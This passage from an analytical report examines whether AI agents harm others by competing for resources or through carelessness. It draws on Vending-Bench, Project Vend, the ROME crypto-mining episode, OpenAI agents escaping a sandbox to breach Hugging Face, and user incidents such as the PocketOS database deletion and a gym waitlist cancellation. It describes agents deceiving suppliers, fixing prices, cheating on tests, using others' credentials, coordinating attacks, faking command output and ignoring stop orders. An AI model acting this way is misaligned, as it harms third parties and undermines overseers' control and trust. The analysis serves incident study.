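The instructions may have encouraged this. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes them as telling the agent to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". A human shopkeeper would be unlikely to take that as permission to cheat customers, but a model that takes instructions literally might.

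How ruthlessly newer Claude models behave has varied from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that testers found none of the deception they had seen before. It also earned much less than its predecessors, partly because it fell for fraudulent suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied again, inventing a cheaper quote from a competing distributor, and that it was the only model to propose fixing prices in an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average of $11,182 while fabricating suppliers' bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

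Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the most recent results, from six solo runs with each model. All three models deceived suppliers, but none colluded on prices. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 had, so deceiving suppliers doesn't guarantee a better score.

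These acts pass the first test for competition, because the harm obtained money that counted towards the score. Andon Labs' standard set-up doesn't allow the other tests. Every agent starts with the same $500, and giving some agents more wouldn't be informative anyway, because the score has no ceiling. Andon Labs could learn more by paying refunds from a separate fund that doesn't affect the score, so that withholding them would gain the agent nothing. An agent that had been protecting its balance should then start paying valid claims, while one that handles complaints badly would keep ignoring them.

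### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, sold snacks and other goods to staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in his blog post *Project Vend*, were to generate profits and not let its balance fall below $0. Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, because the agent made too many mistakes.

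Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, had better tools and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents in the real shop lowered their balance by paying refunds, whereas the simulated Opus 4.6 withheld refunds to raise its own.

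These losses aren't strictly side effects, because profit was the stated task and the agent failed at it rather than harming others to achieve it. Other mistakes came closer to side effects. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also tried to hire an employee to guard the shop for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and beyond its authority. Both times, the agents dropped the plan after a colleague pointed out the problem, which fits ignorance better than a determined pursuit of profit.

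Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting any, which made its quotes higher and more realistic. This procedure reduced carelessness without changing what the agent stood to gain.

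Eagerness to please cost even more when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested a similar pair of agents. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The real shop and Vending-Bench differ in too many ways for the contrast between them to be more than suggestive. The shop used other models with milder instructions, and its customers were colleagues who tried to get bargains out of it for fun. Poor judgement also occurs in the simulation, where GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Running the same model with the same instructions in both would show how much of the difference comes from the simulation.

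### Pressure, and knowing the budget

Simulations can also use shortages to put pressure on models. *PropensityBench* applies six kinds of pressure, including a lack of resources and a lack of time, and models chose harmful tools more often as pressure increased. That overall increase combines shortages with financial pressure, self-preservation and other kinds, so it doesn't show the effect of shortages alone. A deadline can also cause mistakes as well as competition.

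A shortage can motivate an agent only if the agent knows about it. In DECIDE-SIM, each agent sees its remaining power every turn, but an agent working on a long programming task may not know how many tokens it has left. If it skips a check without knowing that tokens are scarce, the shortage can't be its reason, although it may have learned in training to save tokens.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can keep track of their remaining budget. At each step of a task, an agent had to estimate upper and lower bounds for what it had left and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Some budgets covered the agent's own computation and others covered the costs of its actions. Across four environments and five leading agents, task performance correlated only weakly with budget awareness (r ≈ 0.35). A very capable agent may therefore have a poor idea of what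 it has left, which makes competition for tokens a less convincing explanation for the checks it skips. Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve budget awareness, so this may change.

Another experiment varies the slack in this kind of budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model 500 questions to answer, $10,000 to spend and a web search that costs a set amount each time. The price ranges from nothing to $10,000. At $20 the model can afford a search for every question, at $100 it can afford 100 searches, and at $10,000 only one. A model that economises should search less as the price rises above $20, but has no need to save below that. In one version the prompt states how many searches remain, and in another the model has to work it out from the price and the number of searches so far. If a model cuts back only when the prompt states the remaining number, it can economise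 but doesn't keep track by itself.

Some developers may tell agents how much of their budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a small add-on meant to help agents spend well by showing them, at every step, how much of each tool's budget they have used and how much remains. But an agent that sees its budget running out also has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise take. Running the same task with and without the display would show whether it does.

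### Whether the models are playing a game

The main objection to all these simulations is that a model may treat them as games, so the results might show little about how it would treat real people. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. If the customers don't exist, refusing them a refund harms nobody, and bluffing a supplier is ordinary play in a business game. DECIDE-SIM's prompt contains a "social deduction rule", a term from party games in which players try to spot the liar.

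The game alone can't explain the harm, because not every model behaved the same way in it. Opus 4.8 ran the same simulated business without the deception, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely drew on the hospitals' power. But this doesn't show that the models that did cheat would also cheat outside the game, since some people who bluff at poker are careful to pay their debts.

Comparisons between versions are more reliable. Qwen tapped the grid more in the poorest version than in the richest. Both versions are equally artificial, so artificiality cannot explain the difference unless players become more ruthless as a game gets harder, which is possible.

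A third reply is that an agent in real use may not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. It sees customers and suppliers only as text, much as it does in Vending-Bench, and if it wrongly concludes that they are simulated, real people lose money. The harm would then come from both the agent's pursuit of a gain for the task and its mistake about whether the people were real. Project Vend is somewhat reassuring, because the agents in its real shop were generous with refunds. But they ran on Sonnet 4.5 or earlier models, and Anthropic hasn't reported a similar trial of the models that withheld refunds in the simulation.

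## What developers report from their own systems

Developers also train and test agents on real machines, where any GPU time lost is a real loss. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, which is affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba, describes how the team built ROME, an open-source agent. During reinforcement learning, ROME used some of the GPUs provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which at first looks like competition for compute.

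### ROME and the word "instrumental"

The team learned of the mining when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when the team matched the firewall's timestamps to its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the team's reading of the logs, the agent started the relevant steps itself.

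The team says the mining diverted GPU time from training and raised costs. It is harder to judge how much training was displaced, because the account of the incident gives neither the hours lost nor the number of runs involved. The effect also depends on when the mining happened. Elsewhere in the report, the team explains that a few slow practice runs often leave many GPUs underused while the next training step waits for data. Mining during such a gap would mostly have used spare capacity, but at busier times it would have slowed the training.

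The team says that no task required the mining, but it also calls the violations "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. An instrumental act is a means to a further end, and it is hard to identify one here. The training system scored each run on its task, no prompt asked for mining, and the team doesn't mention the agent buying anything or say where the coins went. The mining therefore fails the first test for competition, because nothing suggests that the agent used what it obtained for its task.

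The behavior could still be instrumental in the broad sense of MIRI's model, where an agent takes resources because they would help with almost any goal, but only if the agent expected to have a use for the money. The team quotes none of ROME's reasoning, so its account doesn't support press claims that ROME reasoned that it needed money or compute.

"Carelessness" fits badly too, since setting up a mining program usually takes several deliberate steps. Two mundane explanations are possible. If a run that included mining also happened to solve its task, training could have rewarded the mining along with the useful steps. Or the mining program may have come with the task. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that installed an infected package could have started a miner without meaning to. The suspicious traffic would still have followed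 directly from the agent's commands. The team doesn't say whether it checked for infected packages.

Rerunning the same tasks on clean machines would help test the infected-package explanation. To test for competition, the team could compare tasks where more compute would improve the score with tasks where it wouldn't. The team instead built training examples in which an agent meets such temptations and avoids them. Anyone can run the published version of ROME, but if that version learned from these examples, it is a poor guide to how the earlier version behaved.

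### Other people's servers

The evidence about motive is much better for an incident at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in July 2026 its agents got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, on the same day that METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research.

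In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. While working on these tasks, the agents used several systems that belonged to or served other people.

| What the agents used | Who else depended on it | What the agents wanted from it | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal registry that supplies software packages | OpenAI's other research jobs | A way to exchange messages and reach the internet | An outage on 4 July |
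| At least 41 production servers | Hugging Face and its users | Clues about the test | Loss of control over parts of its systems, and copying of private data |
| An online storage account | A user of another company's service | Space for files and credentials | None that OpenAI found beyond the use of the account |
| A rented container (an isolated computing environment) | A customer of the cloud provider Modal | A base for sending requests elsewhere | Unauthorised control of the container, though not of Modal's own platform |

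The registry is the clearest example of agents using up something that others needed. Heavy agent traffic made it unavailable late on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took it offline the next day to investigate, and its cybersecurity tests didn't resume until 7 July. The outage didn't help the agents, which also depended on the registry, but at least some of the traffic that caused it served their tasks, because they were sharing commands, results and credentials there. The agents that overfished the simulated lake also depleted a resource they depended on.

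Agents had begun using the registry for messages in May, with a harmless request. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't open, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Agents could leave notes without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the registry, which were meant for installing software.

OpenAI replaced the registry's contents after the outage, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages there. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The list of entries became so long that one agent set up its own mailbox, and others copied the idea. Agents also marked shared files with an owner and posted "HOLD" notices so that others wouldn't overwrite their work.

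These conventions suggest that the agents could share a resource reasonably well when crowding got in the way of their own work. But the conventions applied only between agents. One agent found credentials for a cloud computing service, noted, in METR's paraphrase, that the board had no hold on them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It looked for a rule among its fellow agents and didn't consider the account's owner.

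Lim and Neo found that models in ordinary coding sessions seldom used a colleague's credential. At OpenAI, by contrast, one agent found 14 strangers' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents to use. The conditions were very different, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents had been told to break into software, though only the assigned target.

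OpenAI's agents had also used public wikis as message boards. According to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek article based on Reuters reporting, a large group of them took over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating on tests. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found traces of them on its own sites. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that agents attempted edits that never went live and ignored the rule that bots need the community's approval. Some kept notes about their tasks in a shared writing tool, and the foundation thinks the agents may have helped disrupt its sites.

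The agents gained a channel that the tests had not provided, and the burden probably falls on the people who maintain the wiki. A wiki page isn't scarce in the way a GPU hour is, so the agents were competing for access rather than for a share of one budget.

### A breach to get past a check that did not exist

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that could not be solved by the specified route. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a second check, of the record of their work, would reject any flag obtained by another route. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how this check worked.

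OpenAI's own report describes the agents more simply as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's version explains more of the behaviour, because many agents already had the flag and were confident that no proper solution existed. On either account, the agents were trying to get something that would raise their scores, and they harmed Hugging Face as a means of getting it.

OpenAI had never set up the second check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated. They also found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them deceive a scorer. The breach would count as carelessness if the only test were whether the agents used what they obtained from it to complete the task. Their reasoning makes it much more like competition, though they were mistaken about what they could gain.

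If OpenAI had prevented the mistake by telling the agents that it checked only the flag, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They would presumably have cheated by submitting the calculated flags, which would have harmed nobody outside the test but made its results useless. If OpenAI had really used the second check, the agents would have had the same reason to attack without being mistaken.

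### Helping the other agents

Many agents also did things that could not help their own tasks. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their assignment. They reasoned that the research would be useful to the whole group, and they tended to help their peers anyway.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One prominent agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their runs. Agents that had already seen their flags were also good candidates, because the group believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

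The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would never accept such an offer, because it optimizes only its own proxy. Here the group seems to have competed on behalf of its members, spending the budgets of those with the least to lose. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. One researcher suggested to METR that this training could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but METR did not test the idea in its investigation.

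A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that looked at what another agent had uploaded, judged it malicious and refused to take part. An agent in the same test could therefore have the same information as the agents that took part and still decide differently.

### When the proper route was blocked

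OpenAI's figures allow a rough version of the test that blocks the permitted route. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

This is what we would expect if agents turned to the board because they couldn't succeed otherwise. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways. They also keep agents busy for longer. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. An agent that works for days has more chances to find other agents' messages, whatever its motive. Comparing how many agents joined per hour of work on solvable and unsolvable tasks would show how much of the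 47-fold difference remains once time is accounted for.

Training had already rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had broad permissions on the machine, used them to change the time and was rewarded. In another, it had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it and was again rewarded.

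Both shortcuts advanced the stated task, and the agents took them because another route was blocked or difficult. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that such probing was especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing, and that it increased during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Training could have taught the model to judge whether a shortcut is useful, or simply to search its surroundings whenever it gets stuck. The second would be a habit, and the model might keep searching even when it had nothing to gain.

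After the incident, OpenAI also ran a comparison that resembles a controlled experiment, testing how often a model compromises systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. Presumably the agents still had just as much to gain, so the gain alone doesn't explain the behaviour. A short reminder had a similar, though smaller, effect in *Instrumental Choices*. OpenAI gives only the ratio, and it changed the software and instructions together, so it isn't clear which lowered the rate.

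### Alarms, logs and repeated runs

Security alarms played a large part in revealing both incidents. ROME's mining set off a firewall alarm, and OpenAI started the investigation that led it to Hugging Face after a 19 July alert about unusual account activity. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led OpenAI's staff to agents using the registry as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

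An alarm of this kind is good at detecting an agent that tries to access outside resources, but it is unlikely to detect one that overwrites a colleague's file in a folder it is allowed to edit. Incidents that developers find through security monitoring are therefore likely to overrepresent competition relative to carelessness. Anthropic's log of incidents still includes a careless act, the attempt to delete a job because its name resembled the user's, and people can tell without an alarm when an agent has destroyed their database.

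The main strength of developers' reports is that they draw on logs. METR had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, and could follow a plan from the first message to the last attempt. Such records are much better evidence of motive than a list of damaged systems. However, the agents had learned to fake the output of their own commands, and METR found faked passages in about 7% of the records, all of them small trials. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, so the evidence about motive should be less affected. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these assistants sometimes missed data or played down what had happened.

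About 700 agents joined the attack, but they read the same messages and took instructions from the same few coordinators. A change to one early message might have changed hundreds of decisions, so the attack is statistically closer to a single event than to 700 independent runs. The violations during ROME's training recurred in several runs, which is better evidence of a tendency, but the team did not publish how often they occurred.

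A proper comparison would run the same agents twice, telling them once that only the flag counts and once that someone will check how they got it. METR could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down by the end of July. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access either.

### What developers choose to disclose

OpenAI chose the period METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says it considered how its wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stands by its conclusions. A LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the US National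 Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. So far, the only evidence that they did comes from OpenAI.

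Developers also choose when to publish. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's executives knew about the German wiki for weeks and kept it secret while they dealt with the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event.

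More cases became known once OpenAI began to search its records. By early October it was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that the figure covers notifications sent by 26 September. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the organisations suffered, or distinguish agents that were seeking something from agents that got in through carelessness.

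California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. His figure counts alleged incidents, so it neither updates nor contradicts the count of organisations. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

OpenAI has since agreed to give deeper access to the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they may see training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which could let it observe whether agents learn to take what they need or merely to search when stuck. But Apollo can examine only models and periods agreed in advance, according to Inc. Russia, and OpenAI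 may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

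## Cases reported by users

Outside the companies that build agents, reports of damage by an agent usually come from the person who was using it. Users know what they asked for and what they lost, but they seldom have a record of the agent's reasoning. Even so, it is often clear whether the damage helped with the task, which is the first test for resource competition.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

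1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password wasn't the one the system expected.
3. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
4. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
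5. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, the live records that customers relied on.

The deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

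Losing the data did not help the agent with its task, because the deletion freed disk space and the agent's problem was a wrong credential. Wiping a staging disk might conceivably have cleared the credential mismatch, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's efficient robot would then have wiped only that disk. The loss of the live records therefore looks like carelessness, and a bigger storage allowance would not have prevented it.

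The agent's use of the token, however, fits competition for access, because the agent's plan required that access and it went looking for the token only after meeting an obstacle. The agent used nothing up, since PocketOS could still manage its domains with the same token. But without the access the token gave, the agent's mistake about the volume would have done no harm.

The agent could probably have found out what the volume contained with one more request. If that request cost two cents and the data were worth only $10,000, the check was worth making unless the chance of a mistake was below one in 500,000. A shortage of tokens for its own work is therefore unlikely to explain why the agent skipped the check.

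Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane could confirm that the rules it cited matched Cursor's standing instructions and his own, although the one it quoted in full forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and doesn't mention databases. He could not confirm that the agent had guessed, because the conversation already contained the damage and his question, and a language model can write a plausible admission from those alone. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* gives a similar warning about details that come from the chatbot. The case for carelessness is stronger because it rests on what the deletion could achieve, not on the agent's later account.

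Crane puts most of the blame on the surrounding systems, and more on Railway than on Cursor. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems it acts on have to enforce limits. He says Railway let one command destroy live data, gave every token full authority and kept backups on the same volume as the original data.

Railway accepted part of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make clear which one to pick. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made backups look unavailable. The company recovered all the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Computing adds that many users on X thought Crane's own choices were as much to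 blame.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway now applies the same delay to commands sent by software. The delay would help whether an agent deletes something through carelessness or to compete for resources.

### An instruction lost from memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction, which included "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. Screenshots show it running commands to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue sent four messages in three minutes, three of them telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

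Yue blames compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older parts with a shorter summary, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains. Yue's large inbox triggered this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

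If she is right, the emails and the instruction shared the limited space in the context window, and the more email the agent read, the less room there was for anything else. Yue had stated her concern clearly, but the agent went on to work from a summary that left it out.

Yue had also used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. This was the closest any of the users came to comparing matched variants. The small inbox left spare room in the context window and the large one did not, so the failure is consistent with a shortage of space. However, the two inboxes probably differed in other ways too, and she did not repeat the runs.

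But a shortage can cause harm without the agent competing for anything. Yue's instruction was 19 words long, so dropping it freed almost no space. A summary that kept it would have served the task just as well, so losing it was careless. The agent didn't delete the emails to get more room either. Without the instruction, it may simply have assumed that clearing out the inbox was its task.

One remedy is to save rules in a file called MEMORY.md, where, according to Tom's Hardware, they effectively survive compaction. As with the ten GPU hours reserved for a colleague in the earlier example, a small protected reserve is enough. A larger context window would only postpone the problem, because a large enough inbox would still fill it.

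Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, which were too recent to need summarising. Perhaps OpenClaw didn't pass them to the model until the agent had finished what it was doing. Crane mentions that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed that to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent, so what looks like defiance can be a fault in the software around the model.

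### A cloud bill of $6,531

*AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a computer network run by hobbyists, in order to scan it, and its operator ended up with a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The operator stopped the agent after about a day, complaining about the card charges, and then asked the network's mailing list for cryptocurrency donations.

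The operator later said AWS had cut the charge to $1,894, according to Kelly, who wrote about the case for the software company Waxell. The operator said the original bill arose because the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, a file that lists what AWS should set up. Each deployment duplicated servers that were already running.

Some of the spending may have served the task, because a bigger scan needs more computing and this one had almost no natural limit. The agent calculated how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of about 10³⁶ DN42 addresses. At a billion addresses a second, that would take around 40 billion billion years, so another server would always have been useful in principle. But the agent apparently planned to scan much less, and accidental duplicates are an inefficient way to speed up a scan. If the operator's explanation is right, most of the excess was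 due to carelessness. A spending cap would have limited the loss in either case.

Other people may have added to the bill. Lan Tian's account has sections on wasting the agent's AWS traffic and on trying "tarpits", traps that keep an automated visitor busy. Kelly cautions that outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Lan Tian removed unrelated discussion from the published chats. An operator asking for donations also has a reason to make the loss sound as bad as possible.

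### A stranger's place on a waitlist

In the clearest example of competition, an Australian man called Andrew had an OpenClaw agent book his gym classes, and it found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he then asked it to move him up a waitlist. It discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to put the stranger back, it replied that it couldn't.

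A place on a waitlist is a strictly rival resource, since Andrew could move up only if someone ahead of him left. The cancellation moved his request up one place and left the other member worse off.

In the message quoted by Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent described the cancellation as a test, saying it had tried the flaw on the person in first place. Cancelling someone behind Andrew would have tested the flaw equally well without moving him up. This suggests that the agent chose that person to get Andrew the place, although it may have picked the first name on the list without considering the effect. Repeating the request on a dummy booking system, with Andrew already first in some runs, would show whether the agent still cancelled anyone when he had nothing to gain.

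Whether the events happened as described is less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates them to 30 April, names the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and lists only two reports, a first-person post by Andrew and an article by the broadcaster ABC that also relied on him. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, notes that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. He has since deleted his post.

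### A network starved of computing power

Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, has described an agent that attacked other programs to get more computing power. His account appears in Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*, apparently from late 2025. A company had given the agent a cyber defence task but not enough computing power. The agent didn't report the shortage, but first tried to obtain more resources and then overloaded the systems around it until they crashed, assuming this would leave more for itself.

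If this is accurate, the agent competed for compute much as Monday's agent did on Mira's machine. It shut down other people's processes that were using compute it needed.

Ynetnews doesn't report whether the crashes gave the agent any extra computing power. It also says the AI "accidentally caused" the attack because of a poor instruction, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate sabotage. An agent can crash a system unintentionally by sending too many requests, as OpenAI's agents did with the package registry. Logs of what the agent wrote before the crashes could help show whether they were deliberate, but neither Lahav nor Ynetnews cites any, and Lahav hasn't named the company.

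In March 2026, Lahav told the press again about what is probably the same case. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability’* places it at an unnamed Californian company, where an agent seeking more computing power attacked other parts of the network and a critical system collapsed. This account adds little support because it comes from the same person. Irregular works closely with the leading AI developers and could well have seen such an incident, but it also makes money from the danger that the story illustrates. Its own tests have also gone wrong, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports.

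### How far the cases can be trusted

In the table, confidence covers both whether the events happened as described and whether the verdict follows from them.

| Case | Resource | Who else depended on it | What the task gained | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: deletion | Live database | Rental firms and their customers | Nothing | Carelessness | High |
| PocketOS: token | Access to the hosting account | PocketOS | A way to carry out the agent's plan | Competition for access | Medium |
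| Inbox | Context window | Yue, whose instruction needed space in it | Almost nothing | Carelessness during a shortage | Medium |
| DN42 | Money | The operator | Possibly a faster scan | Mostly carelessness | Low |
| Gym | Place on a waitlist | Another member | One place | Competition | Medium |
| Irregular | Computing power | The rest of the company | Unknown | Competition, if the account is right | Low |

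The table can't show which kind of side effect is more common. Each case is a single run, apart from Yue's informal trial on a smaller inbox. Nobody knows how often the same agent would have deleted the volume if its credential had worked, or left the waitlist alone if Andrew had been first.

Several reports of one case can also rest on a single person's word. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian government's cyber security agency, discusses the gym incident as an example of the risks of AI agents, but takes the facts from ABC. Most coverage of PocketOS repeats Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway had recovered anything. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs described up to three months of data as permanently lost. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant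 data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

Dramatic cases also spread most widely, and commentators tend to group them. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) presents three incidents from three successive weeks as a pattern: an agent's published attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, the deletion of Yue's emails, and ROME's mining. But Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction, while the motive for ROME's mining is unknown. Three incidents in three weeks also mean little unless we know how many agents were running and how many caused no trouble.

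Users are most likely to notice their own losses, such as a missing database, an emptied inbox or a large bill. They are less likely to notice when an agent takes something from a stranger, and they have less reason to complain because the task has gone well. Andrew found out about the other gym member only because his agent told him. Users' reports may therefore make competition look less common than it is when strangers are harmed, whereas security alarms probably make it look more common than it is.

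## Counts of overspending and of load on shared services

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents cost their users more than intended, many more than the press has covered. The incidents span 21 frameworks (software packages for building agents). Khan's descriptions point mostly to faulty accounting and runaway loops, with no sign of agents that overspent because the extra money helped their task. By contrast, agents that load websites can compete with people even when everything works as designed, because they use capacity that other visitors need and pay the site nothing for it.

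### How Khan found and sorted the incidents

Khan searched the public bug trackers of popular open-source projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports: 63 incidents, 28 gaps that a framework's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

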